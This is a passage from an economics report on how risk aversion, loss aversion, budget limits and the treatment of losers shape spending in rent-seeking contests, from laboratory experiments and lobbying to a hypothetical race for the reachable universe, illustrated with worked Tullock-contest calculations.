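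Only the first row of the table satisfies Cornes and Hartley's assumptions. For utilities with constant relative risk aversion, they require every rival's wealth to exceed the value of the prize, so that no rival could be ruined by spending up to that value. The free-entry argument extends the formula to rivals with less wealth, because when there are enough rivals, each spends too little to come close to ruin. If a thousand rivals with logarithmic utility compete for a prize worth 100 times the wealth of each, each spends about 0.5% of its wealth.

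### Two rivals with a lot to lose

The formula does not cover a contest between two or three rivals, who may each have to stake a large part of their wealth. Each rival still spends until the gain from another dollar equals its cost, but now measures both in utility. For two identical rivals in a Tullock contest with r = 1, the outlays are as follows.

| Prize ÷ one rival's wealth | Risk-neutral | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
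|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% of wealth | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 250% | 61% | 32% |
| 100 | 2,500% | 75% | 33% |

The risk-neutral rivals in the last two rows would need to borrow. Risk-averse rivals never stake everything, because for them the harm of ruin outweighs the benefit of any prize. With logarithmic utility, the share of their wealth they stake keeps rising towards 100 per cent as the prize grows, while at γ = 2 it never exceeds a third.

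In the last row, the two rivals with logarithmic utility together spend only 1.5 per cent of the prize, although each spends three-quarters of its wealth. For prizes of that size, the share of wealth they spend is a better measure of how hard the rivals are competing than the share of the prize.

Risk aversion reduces spending less when there are only two rivals. When the prize equals each rival's wealth, logarithmic utility reduces total spending by 11 per cent with two rivals, compared with 31 per cent with a large number of rivals.

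Risk aversion reduces spending by two rivals more if the largest outlay wins. Hillman and Samet describe rivals who choose their outlays at random. If the rivals are risk-averse, every outlay they might choose must give them the same expected utility as staying out. When two rivals have logarithmic utility and the prize equals each rival's wealth, their total spending averages about 82 per cent of the prize, compared with 100 per cent for risk-neutral rivals.

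### Why cautious rivals sometimes spend more

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, showed that risk aversion can either raise or lower spending that improves the odds of winning, but always reduces spending that enlarges the prize. An example of the second kind is lobbying to make a monopoly more lucrative before anyone knows who will hold it. A rival pays to enlarge the prize whether it wins or loses but benefits only if it wins, so this spending increases its risk by widening the gap between the good outcome and the bad one.

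Spending more to improve the odds has a mixed effect on risk, because it makes losing less likely but increases the loss. Suppose two rivals each spend 25 on a prize of 100, and one considers spending 26. Its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 per cent, and its average gain would hardly change. It would be down 26 instead of 25 if it lost, and up 74 instead of 75 if it won. A risk-averse rival might care more about either the better odds or the larger loss.

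Which matters more depends on how marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, changes with wealth. For two identical rivals at r = 1, each rival's outlay works out as

x = (R/4) × (average marginal utility over the whole range from losing to winning) / (average of marginal utility at the two ends).

The risk-neutral outlay is a quarter of the prize, so the fraction determines how far risk-averse spending departs from that amount. If marginal utility falls linearly as wealth rises, the two averages are equal and risk-averse rivals spend exactly as much as risk-neutral ones. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, found this result for quadratic utility, and it holds for a prize of any size.

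If marginal utility is convex, it falls steeply at low wealth and more gently at high wealth. Economists call this property prudence. The curve lies below the straight line joining its ends, so average marginal utility over the range is smaller than the average of its values at the two ends, and each rival spends less than a quarter of the prize. A prudent person is especially averse to risks that make bad outcomes worse, and a larger outlay makes losing worse.

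Treich (2009), in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games*, proved that prudence is sufficient for risk-averse rivals to spend less than risk-neutral ones. This holds for any number of identical rivals and any regular rule that converts spending into probabilities of winning. With two rivals, prudence is also necessary. With more than two, each is more likely to lose than to win, so the loser's high marginal utility gets more weight, which reduces spending further.

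Prudence can fail when rivals want to pay off a debt. Suppose two rivals value every dollar equally until they are 50 richer than now, and value each further dollar half as much. They are risk-averse, but for a prize of 100 they spend 30 each, more than the 25 they would spend if they were risk-neutral. Most of the prize goes towards the debt, so winning is worth nearly the full 100, while each dollar spent matters only half as much to a winner. If the debt were only 10, they would spend 22 each.

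Such cases are probably uncommon. Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016), in *Risky Rents*, point out that anyone who becomes less averse to a gamble of fixed size as their wealth grows is prudent. Both utility functions in the tables have this property. Exceptions seem more likely among organisations that must hit a target, such as a firm that will shut down unless it raises a certain sum.

Treich's result compares risk-averse rivals with risk-neutral ones, so it does not imply that risk-averse rivals would spend even less if they became more risk-averse. *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (2017) gives a sufficient condition for this when there are two rivals, which involves how their prudence compares at the two levels of risk aversion. When there are enough rivals, no such condition is necessary, because Cornes and Hartley show that the more risk-averse group always spends less.

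The second limit is that Treich's result may not hold for favourites. Cornes and Hartley extend it to unequal rivals, but only if none has more than an even chance of winning. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of winning faces a small risk of a large loss. Spending more reduces that risk, much as buying insurance does, so a risk-averse favourite may have reason to spend heavily.

### When the bill comes, and who pays it

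In all of these models, the rival pays for the contest when it learns the result, but research and lobbying usually cost money years earlier. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, places the spending before the result and finds that risk aversion then lowers spending without requiring prudence, given a limit on the contestants' wealth.

When rivals pay now for a prize awarded later, the outlay reduces their present wealth rather than the wealth they would have after losing. Each rival gives up a certain sum for a better chance of being richer later. A risk-averse rival values the prize at less than its size suggests. If it is no richer now than it would be later after losing, paying now also hurts at least as much as paying after a loss would. Both effects tend to reduce spending. Experiments also suggest that more risk-averse people spend less in contests.

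Timing also changes the effect of wealth. In Menegatti's model, a rival that is richer now spends more because it misses the money less, while one that expects to be richer later spends less because it needs the prize less. If the spending and the prize come at the same time, both effects apply. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, find that the net effect depends so much on the type of contest that theory cannot support a general claim that the rich lobby more. Spending does rise with wealth when there are many rivals with logarithmic utility. For a prize of 100, total spending is 24 if each rival owns 10, 69 if each owns 100, and 95 if each owns 1,000.

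Menegatti also describes a 2018 result by Liu and colleagues that risk aversion raises offers if only the winner has to pay. That arrangement resembles an ordinary auction more than a contest. Bidders pay only when they have just won and can best afford it, so cautious bidders will promise more for better odds of winning.

Risk aversion does not reduce spending if the prize has a known value and is divided so that each rival receives a share equal to what would have been its chance of winning all of it. The rivals then bear no risk, and at r = 1 two risk-averse rivals spend 25 each on a prize of 100, just as risk-neutral ones would. They are better off than if they had competed for the whole prize, because each is certain to get half. If the value of the prize is uncertain, Guigou and colleagues show that risk aversion lowers spending, with or without prudence, because a larger share is then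 like a larger holding of a risky investment.

### Counting the risk as a cost

Lower outlays leave more of the prize, but risk-averse contestants also bear risk that they would pay to avoid. In *Risk Aversion and the Full Costs of Rent-Seeking*, Allard (1999) argues that once this cost is included, risk aversion substantially increases dissipation, except where strong risk aversion is combined with strong asymmetry between the rivals.

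With free entry, many contestants with logarithmic utility together spend 69 per cent of the prize when it equals each contestant's wealth. The other 31 per cent is compensation for risk, not profit, because entry continues until taking part is no better than staying out. Allard therefore counts the whole prize as dissipated, as Posner did, though for a different reason.

With two rivals, risk aversion lowers spending but raises the full cost of the contest. Suppose each rival owns 100 and the prize is 100. Risk-neutral rivals spend 50 in total and expect to gain the other 50. Rivals with logarithmic utility spend 44.7 in total, but each values the gamble, after spending, as much as a certain gain of 17.4, or 34.9 for both. The full cost, which is the prize minus these gains, rises from 50 to 65, of which about 20 is the cost of bearing risk.

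It is debatable how much of this loss comes from competition. If the same two people tossed a coin for the prize and spent nothing, each would value the toss at 41.4, and 17 of the 100 would still be lost. Most of the loss from risk in this example arises because an indivisible prize goes to one person, and it would remain if the rivals agreed to stop spending. Lobbying also uses up labour that could have produced something else, whereas risk uses up no resources, and shareholders with small stakes in both rivals would barely notice it. Allard's measure is suited to estimating what a contest is worth to those in it, but outlays remain the better measure of the resources it takes from everyone else.

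### The cautious leave first

The formula for a large number of contestants assumes that they all have the same attitude to risk. If their attitudes vary, using an average usually underestimates spending, because the cautious tend not to take part.

When r is 1 and the others already spend Y in total, a rival's first dollar gives it a chance of about 1/Y of winning, which is worth [u(R) − u(0)]/Y in utility. Spending the dollar lowers its utility by u′(0), since it will almost certainly lose. The rival therefore spends the dollar only if Y is less than [u(R) − u(0)]/u′(0). This is the same expression as before, so a rival stays out once the others spend as much as a large group of rivals like itself would.

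For a prize of 100 and rivals who own 100 each, a rival stays out once the others' total spending reaches 100 if that rival is risk-neutral, 69 with logarithmic utility, or 50 with a relative risk aversion of 2. Three rivals with logarithmic utility together spend 53, which keeps out any number of rivals with a relative risk aversion of 2. Four risk-neutral rivals together spend 75, which keeps out both other groups.

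Cornes and Hartley conclude that as the least risk-averse players become more numerous, total spending approaches what those players would spend if they competed only with each other. In an earlier paper, *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (2000), they constructed a series of ever-larger contests in which every player is strictly risk-averse but the prize is fully dissipated in the limit. This can happen if the risk aversion of the added players approaches zero as the contests grow. Knowing that everyone dislikes risk is therefore not enough to predict that total spending will be well below the prize's value.

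Whether a rival stays in the contest depends on efficiency as well as tolerance for risk. If dollars spent by rivals with logarithmic utility bought twice as much effort as anyone else's, those rivals would stay until total effort reached 139, while risk-neutral rivals would leave at 100. A large number of these risk-averse but efficient rivals would then be the only ones left, and together they would spend 69 per cent of the prize. When r is below 1, no rival leaves, because the first penny improves the odds of winning so sharply that it is always worth spending.

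Even among identical rivals, it may be unclear who will compete. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten equally risk-averse players and a prize set at 100. In one equilibrium, all ten spend 5.6 each. In another, any three of them spend 18.4 each and the other seven spend nothing. Total spending is about the same, at 56 and 55, but the three active players are better off than when all ten compete.

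It takes several risk-neutral rivals to drive the risk-averse ones out of the contest. If only one joins a very large crowd with logarithmic utility, again with a prize of 100 and wealth of 100 each, total spending stays at about 69, because the crowd cuts its spending by as much as the newcomer adds. The newcomer spends 21 and wins 31 per cent of the time, while each member of the crowd has almost no chance of winning.

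## What people spend in laboratory and political contests

If two risk-neutral people compete for $8 in a Tullock contest with r = 1, each spends $2 in equilibrium. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt tested this in 1989 in the first laboratory experiment on such a contest. Participants faced different opponents across rounds and could spend up to $12 in each round. They spent $2.24 on average, 12 per cent more than the equilibrium amount, and some spent far more than others.

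Most later experiments have found a larger excess. Typically, two to four students each receive a budget of tokens, which they can keep or spend on chances to win a prize. A computer draws the winner, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. The group often plays 20 or 30 rounds, and the experimenter exchanges tokens for cash at the end.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experimental studies of contests. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 per cent. At that rate, two rivals together spend 86 per cent of the prize's value instead of 50, and four spend 129 per cent instead of 75. In several of the studies, participants lost money on average, though they could have spent nothing and lost nothing.

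The excess grows with the number of rivals. Lim, Matros and Turocy ran contests for a prize of 1,000 tokens with groups of three sizes, and Sheremeta reports these averages:

| Rivals | Equilibrium outlay each | Actual outlay each | Equilibrium total ÷ prize | Actual total ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 0.89 | 2.93 |

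People spent about as much against eight rivals as against one, when they should have cut back by more than half. Average spending usually falls a little as people practice over the rounds, but it stays above the equilibrium amount.

People also overspend when the biggest spender wins. In *Contests with money and time*, Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018) ran all-pay auctions in which participants bid either money or their own time. Average earnings were negative in both kinds of auction.

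The theory is better at predicting the direction of changes in spending. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta 2018) reports that experiments mostly confirm that total spending rises with the prize and the number of rivals, and falls when the rivals are unevenly matched.

### Why people overspend

Some people may simply enjoy winning. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) describes a direct test in which people competed in groups of four for 120 tokens over 30 rounds, then played once more for a prize worth nothing. Although they knew they would have to pay whatever they bid, more than 40 per cent bid something in the last round. Those who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more for the real one, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Some participants may have been confused or thought the experimenter wanted them to bid.

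Enjoyment of winning cannot by itself explain the results in the table above. If winning feels worth an extra 30 tokens on a prize of 100, everyone spends 30 per cent more, however many rivals there are. But in the table, the excess rises from 30 per cent with two rivals to 230 per cent with nine.

Others may care about earning more than their rivals. Suppose two people compete for 100 tokens and each cares only about the gap between their earnings. Winning rather than losing changes that gap by 200 tokens, because it also keeps the prize from the other person, so each spends 50 instead of 25. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 per cent of their participants cared about relative earnings. But if people compare themselves with the average of their rivals, this motive weakens as the group grows, because keeping the prize from eight people lowers their average by only an eighth of the prize's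 value. This motive therefore fits the table no better than enjoyment of winning does.

Mistakes are a better explanation, because a confused participant who picks any amount up to the budget at random will spend the same on average against one rival or eight. Sheremeta tested this by varying the spending limit. Four people competed for 120 tokens, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Participants spent 29.3 on average when the limit was 60 and 21.0 when it was 40. Neither limit should have affected someone who had worked out the best outlay, but random choices would average 30 and 20.

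The limits were also the participants' budgets, so those with the higher limit were richer. Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed the data from the 30 studies and found that the excess first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize. They suggest that wealth matters alongside mistakes.

Mistakes in these contests are hard to unlearn because they reduce a player's average earnings by only a few tokens. If four people compete for 100 tokens and one of them spends 37.5 while the others spend the equilibrium 18.75, her average gain falls from 6.25 tokens to 2.5. She will hardly notice this over a few rounds, because in each round she either wins 100 or gets nothing.

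Wrong guesses about rivals' spending are not enough to explain the excess. At r = 1, a risk-neutral person who wants only money should never spend more than a quarter of the prize, whatever she expects her rivals to spend, but all three averages in the table are above a quarter.

People may also misjudge the odds. In the standard account of this bias, they overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. With 15 rivals, this would raise each person's outlay from about 6 per cent of the prize to 7 per cent. With two, it would lower each outlay from 25 per cent to 13 per cent, yet outlays in two-person experiments are almost always above 25 per cent. This bias may add to overspending in large groups, but something else must outweigh it in pairs.

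Some experimenters have replaced the draw with a rule that divides the prize in proportion to spending. Chowdhury and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the excess. Their result does not show whether the uncertainty or the single winner causes the excess, because the rule removes both. It also may not be reliable, because a 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues found an excess of about 30 per cent with a divided prize.

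*Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta, 2018) tested the main explanations for overspending on the same people in an eight-part experiment. It found support for all of them, but impulsiveness, measured by a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, mattered most. People who act on their first idea seem to spend too much, which again suggests that mistakes explain much of the overspending.

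### Do cautious people spend less?

In 1991, Millner and Pratt returned to their $8 contest and compared more and less risk-averse people. The less risk-averse spent $2.45 on average, 23 per cent above the equilibrium amount, and the more risk-averse spent less. Several later experiments found the same pattern. In their 2015 survey of contest experiments, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta concluded that risk aversion cannot explain overspending.

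These results match the direction of the effect in the theory but do not test its mechanism. The theory predicts a noticeable effect only when the stakes are large compared with a rival's wealth. In an $8 contest, someone with $10,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2 should spend within a cent of what a risk-neutral person spends. People who avoid small gambles in a laboratory must have some other reason, such as a dislike of losing any money. The experiments therefore cannot show how much risk aversion would reduce spending when a rival has to stake most of its wealth.

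### An AI race with £2 at stake

In a more recent experiment, people chose how much risk to take in a race instead of how much to spend. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025 for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

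Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would take fewer risks at 90 per cent than at 60, but the rates of unsafe choices were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 per cent. Their other prediction, that attitudes to risk would affect people's choices, also failed. In the 10 per cent treatment, which they added later, the rate was 64 per cent, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

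The clearest other pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent had made an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This estimate was barely significant, and it lost significance without players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. When the analysis allowed each pair its own baseline, the effects of position and of the opponent's last move both narrowly missed significance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not establish cause and effect.

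Even players without a taste for risk could have reason to make unsafe choices. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses safe development, a single unsafe choice wins outright. Even in the 90 per cent treatment, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything and raises average earnings from 59 tokens to about 99. A player who is half a step behind has a similar reason to catch up. The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's risks by taking their own, but players risked only their own £2, and an accident harmed nobody else.

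### Why lobbying looks so cheap

Outside the laboratory, people seem to spend too little. Tullock pointed out that lobbyists often spend tiny amounts compared with the favours they seek, which economists call the Tullock paradox. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) mentions two of his examples: dairy farmers seeking government funds and American steel producers seeking a ban on Korean imports.

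Good measurements are rare, because a researcher has to know both what the favour was worth and what every contestant spent, including those who failed. One of the few comes from the US government's lottery for mobile telephone licences. *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) cites an estimate by Hazlett and Michaels that the cost of preparing applications used up about 38 per cent of what the licences were worth, which is substantial but far from full dissipation. Some of the Tullock paradox, that lobbying expenditure looks small relative to the favours at stake, may come from counting only visible lobbying, since Posner argued that most of the cost lies in failed attempts that nobody notices.

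Risk aversion and unequal valuations both reduce spending, as earlier sections showed. Lobbying groups may also spend less because they find it hard to get their members to pay. Suppose two industries of 100 firms each compete for a favour worth $100 million, which the winning industry's firms would share equally. Each firm stands to gain only $1 million, and it benefits from the others' lobbying even if it pays nothing. At r = 1, each industry spends a total of $250,000. If each industry were a single company, it would spend $25 million. But in experiments, people contribute much more to their groups than such calculations imply, and groups overspend even more than individuals do.

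Cornes and Hartley propose loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Let θ be the value of a gain relative to an equal loss, so that θ is 1 for someone without loss aversion. At r = 1, each of n rivals then spends

x = θV(n − 1) / [n² − (1 − θ)(2n − 1)].

Evidence from other settings suggests that θ is about one half. Two rivals competing for 100 would then spend 20 each instead of 25. As the number of rivals grows, total spending approaches θV, or half the prize. Small entry costs do not account for the rest of the prize, as they do when a low r causes the shortfall.

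Unlike risk aversion, loss aversion reduces spending even when the prize is small compared with the rivals' wealth, so it could affect a large company seeking a modest favour. Cornes and Hartley suggest that a manager may find it hard to justify money spent on lobbying that wins nothing. But loss aversion accounts for at most about half of the shortfall in spending, which leaves most of the paradox unexplained if lobbyists spend only a few per cent of what a favour is worth.

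In 2008, Xiaojing Kong tested whether more loss-averse people spend less, using groups of three competing for 200 tokens. They did, but even the most loss-averse spent more than the equilibrium amount. The less loss-averse spent 80.6 tokens, compared with an equilibrium of 44.4. Loss aversion helps explain why some people spend less than others, but some other motive raised everyone's spending.

Dickson and colleagues try to explain both low spending on lobbying and high spending in laboratory experiments. In their model, rivals divide the prize in proportion to their spending, and each additional dollar of the prize is worth less to them. Suppose a rival values a share of z dollars as much as 10√z dollars of spending. Two rivals would then spend a total of $5 on a prize of $2, but only $500 on a prize of $20,000.

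This explanation may work for lobbyists who seek public funds or a favourable policy. It is less convincing for the laboratory, where the prize and the spending are both cash, so a small prize is no reason to spend more than a dollar to win a dollar.

### From students to states and companies

The directional results are the safest to apply elsewhere, because experimenters have found them under many different rules and they do not depend on people choosing exactly the right amount. If closely matched students spend more than mismatched ones, the same is probably true of companies.

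The size of the excess is much less likely to carry over. In most experiments, participants could spend at least as much as the prize was worth, which left them room to overspend. Sheremeta's review lists five experiments in which the budget was smaller than the prize. Spending in those five ranged from 30 per cent below the equilibrium amount to 50 per cent above it, all below the median excess of 72 per cent. Rivals competing for something worth far more than they own cannot spend more than the prize is worth, although they can still stake too much of what they have.

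Organisations may also make fewer mistakes than individuals. When Sheremeta and Zhang had pairs of people discuss each bid and decide together, the pairs spent 25 per cent less than individuals, though still well above the equilibrium amount. But students in experiments get many rounds to learn from their mistakes, while a race for a decisive lead might happen only once. Sheremeta's 2014 review left open whether people overspend when the stakes are high.

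Loss aversion reduces spending less when the prize protects something the contestant already has. If losses count twice as much as gains, a firm that would be no worse off without a $100 favour values it at about $50 when deciding how much to spend. If half of the $100 is protection against losing something the firm already has, the firm values the favour at about $75. A government that expects second place to mean subjection is mostly protecting what it has, so loss aversion would reduce its spending much less than a lobbyist's. It might not reduce the government's spending at all, and could even increase it.

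## When the prize is the reachable universe

A government that fears subjection would compete hard just to keep what it has. If the winner also gets everything a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, each rival stands to gain vastly more than it already owns. The calculations for risk-averse rivals covered prizes only up to 100 times each rival's wealth, and the reachable universe is a much larger prize.

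### How large the prize is

According to *A Map of the Universe*, the most distant galaxies still within reach have a redshift of 1.69, meaning that the expansion of the universe has stretched their light to 2.69 times its original wavelength. By the paper's figures, radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. At the paper's assumed density, those stars fill a sphere with a radius of about 15 billion light-years, roughly a third of the radius of the observable universe.

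Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a higher figure of 10^22 stars in 20 billion galaxies. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, and slower spacecraft would reach fewer stars. But a fivefold or even hundredfold difference in that number hardly matters when the prize is so much larger than anything the rivals own.

Energy gives a rough comparison with present resources. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much. *A Map of the Universe* puts the average star at about a twentieth of the Sun's brightness in blue light. If that ratio holds for total output, 2 × 10^21 stars emit about as much power as 10^20 Suns, or roughly 10^33 times what humanity uses now.

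Multiplying the world's annual income by the same factor would give a prize worth more than 10^47 dollars a year. Nobody could pay or receive such a sum, because there would be nobody to buy so much from. Measuring both the prize and the outlays in resources makes more sense.

### Contests with a spending limit

Two risk-neutral rivals in a Tullock contest with r = 1 each want to spend a quarter of the prize. If the prize is 10^20 units, that is 2.5 × 10^19 units each. A rival that owns only one unit will therefore spend it, and would pay almost any price for a second unit to spend.

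Decisiveness and the number of rivals, which determined spending in ordinary contests, now make almost no difference to it. Decisiveness, r, would have to fall below 4 × 10^−20 before either rival kept anything back. With eight billion rivals instead of two, each would still want to spend more than 10 billion units. Spending and the odds of winning depend instead on how much each rival owns at the start. If one owns three units and the other owns one, both spend everything and the richer one has a three in four chance of winning.

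*Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) studies Tullock contests in which rivals cannot afford to spend as much as they would like. As Schroyen and Treich summarise the results, a rival never spends less when its budget is larger, and budget limits lower total spending. Suppose the prize is 100, r is 1 and one of two rivals has only 10 to spend. It spends all 10, and the other's best reply is to spend 21.6. Together they spend 31.6, compared with 50 if both had enough money.

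Che and Gale also found that a less decisive contest can use up more of the prize than a more decisive one. With the same two rivals, if the largest outlay is certain to win, the richer one can secure the prize by spending slightly more than 10. The poorer one therefore stays out nine times in ten, and together they spend only 10 on average. At r = 1, the poorer rival's 10 gives it about a one-in-three chance, so it competes and the richer rival has to spend more.

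A cap on budgets may raise total spending, according to work by Che and Gale (1997, 1998) cited in Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam's *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (2019). This can happen when one rival values the prize much more than the other. In an all-pay auction, rivals who value the prize at 100 and 50 spend 37.5 between them on average. If neither can spend more than 24, both spend 24, for a total of 48. The cap prevents the first rival from outspending the second, which then has an even chance of winning and no reason to stay out.

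Baik and colleagues also tested the effect of budgets in the laboratory. Participants competed in groups of three for 180 tokens, and the equilibrium outlay was 40 each. Those with a budget of 90 spent 46 on average, those with 180 spent 70, and those with 540 spent 46. In theory the budget should have made no difference, because even the smallest was larger than 40. Adding a fixed payment to the budget of 180 also lowered spending, which suggests that richer participants cared less about winning. But everyone in the experiment could afford the equilibrium outlay, so it is weak evidence about contests in which nobody can afford it.

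Rivals who run out of money might try to borrow. Che and Gale warn that when bidders must borrow, their total spending may understate the loss. For example, if a rival raises 10 units to spend on the contest and uses up another 2 in fees and negotiation, the loss is 12.

A rival could also offer investors a share of the prize. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of new professional golfers, whose sponsors pay their expenses in return for part of any winnings. A rival for the cosmic endowment could promise an investor a galaxy in return for a small loan, but nobody could force a winner with a decisive advantage to keep that promise. To the extent that investors trusted such promises, the contest would draw in bystanders' wealth as well as the rivals'.

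### What two rivals would stake

The following example was worked out for this report. Two rivals each own 1 unit, the prize is 10^20 units and r is 1. The loser keeps whatever it did not spend. These numbers overstate the rivals' resources relative to the prize. Even if each already controlled the whole output of a star like the Sun, the starlight within reach would be about 10^20 times as much.

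Risk-neutral rivals spend everything, for the reason already given. To find what rivals with logarithmic utility spend, suppose that both spend x and one considers spending slightly more. Each extra unit would raise its chance of winning by 1/(4x). Winning rather than losing is worth almost exactly ln(R/(1 − x)), where R is the prize and 1 − x is what the rival has left. The extra spending matters only if the rival loses, since it would hardly be noticeable to someone who owned 10^20 units. Losing happens half the time, so the cost per unit is ½ × 1/(1 − x). Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

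x = ½(1 − x) ln(R/(1 − x)).

When R is 10^20, x is about 0.96. Each rival spends 96 per cent of what it owns.

If relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. The prize is so large that winning takes a rival almost all the way to this ceiling. Winning is then worth (1 − x)^(1−γ)/(γ − 1), and the cost per unit is ½(1 − x)^(−γ). Setting the benefit equal to the cost as before gives 1 − x = 2(γ − 1)x, or

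x = 1/(2γ − 1).

The formula no longer depends on the size of the prize. Each rival spends a third of its wealth at γ = 2 and a ninth at γ = 5, as the table shows for several prizes.

| Prize ÷ one rival's wealth | Risk-neutral | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% of wealth | 75% | 33% | 11% |
| 10^6 | 100% | 89% | 33% | 11% |
| 10^20 | 100% | 96% | 33% | 11% |
| 10^33 | 100% | 98% | 33% | 11% |

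The last two columns stay the same because a rival with a ceiling on its utility gets most of the benefit from its first small gains. At γ = 2, going from one unit to two provides half of all the utility that any prize could add. At γ = 5, it provides 94 per cent. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a larger prize always justifies a somewhat larger stake.

These differences are negligible relative to the prize. Two risk-neutral rivals use up 2 parts in 10^20 of it, and two rivals with γ = 5 use up about 2 parts in 10^21. Risk aversion still lowers the dissipation ratio, but the ratio is close to zero in every case.

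If the two rivals were risk-neutral and together owned all the world's present wealth, they would spend all of it on the contest. With logarithmic utility they would spend 96 per cent, and at γ = 5 they would spend 11 per cent. Ordinary caution therefore does little to limit spending. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse every fair bet and never risk everything she owns, but she would still give up nearly all of it for an even chance at a prize this size. Rivals would keep a large share of their present wealth only if their utility curved more strongly than a logarithm.

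Real rivals could not spend everything, because a state has to feed its people and a company has to keep its staff. The percentages are better read as shares of what a rival could spare and still compete.

### When saving does not help the loser

A loser in this example can still enjoy what it saved. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, also considered contests with limited liability, in which a loser ends up equally badly off however much it spent. Schroyen and Treich suggest thinking of a loser that dies. Its utility is then zero whether or not it saved anything, so a rival's expected utility is

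p × u(w − x),

where p is its chance of winning, w is its wealth and x is its outlay.

In such a contest, saving benefits only the winner. If the winner receives 10^20 units, it will hardly care whether it still has the one unit it started with. Every rival therefore spends everything, whatever its attitude to risk. Rivals with γ = 5, who spent a ninth of their wealth when losers could keep their savings, now spend all of it.

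When the stakes are smaller, limited liability makes cautious rivals spend more than less cautious ones. Suppose two rivals own 100 each, the winner keeps what it has not spent, and the loser keeps nothing. Risk-neutral rivals spend 33 each. If each rival's utility is instead the square root of its wealth, which makes it moderately risk-averse, they spend 50 each. When one rival of each kind competes, the cautious one spends about 47 and the risk-neutral one about 36, so the cautious one wins 56 per cent of the time. Skaperdas and Gan find that under limited liability the more risk-averse rival always has the better chance of winning.

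A rival here feels the cost only if it wins and can afford it, as in contests where only the winner pays its offer. Liu and colleagues show that caution raises spending in those contests for any number of identical rivals and under several ways of charging the winner.

A harsher defeat does not by itself make cautious rivals spend more. Suppose the winner confiscates 99 per cent of the loser's savings. At γ = 2, each rival still spends a third of its wealth, just as it would if the loser kept them all. The loser keeps only a hundredth of each unit it saves, but it is so poor that this hundredth matters as much to it as the whole unit would if nothing were confiscated. Caution still restrains spending as long as saving makes some difference to how the loser ends up.

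A cautious rival's spending therefore depends on how it expects the winner to treat the loser. Two governments might both hold back if each expected to keep its territory and savings after losing. If each expected the winner to kill or completely dispossess it, both would spend all they could, even though neither wanted to own a galaxy.

### Linear and satiable values

When losers can keep their savings, the result depends on how much a rival cares about resources far beyond what it has now. A rival with linear values considers twice the resources twice as good, without limit, so it is risk-neutral over the cosmic endowment. A rival with satiable values gets nearly everything it wants from a small share.

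Most people and institutions do not seem to have linear values. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that a person will not usually bet all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, because most resources bring them diminishing returns. He adds that this need not be true of an AI, which could have goals that each additional unit of resources serves equally well.

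Refusing these bets shows that people are risk-averse, but not how risk-averse they are. Both bets are fair, so anyone with γ above zero would refuse them, including the owner with logarithmic utility who would stake 96 per cent of her wealth on the cosmic endowment. Choices about ordinary sums of money cannot establish whether present wealth would be safe, because that depends on whether γ is well above 1 for gains 10^20 times larger than any people have ever had to choose between.

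A person who wants nothing more for herself might still want more resources for moral reasons. If she thinks every flourishing life adds the same amount of good wherever it is, she will value a second galaxy full of such lives as much as the first. Forethought calculates that on such linear views, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value that is possible, assuming the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to extremely good use.

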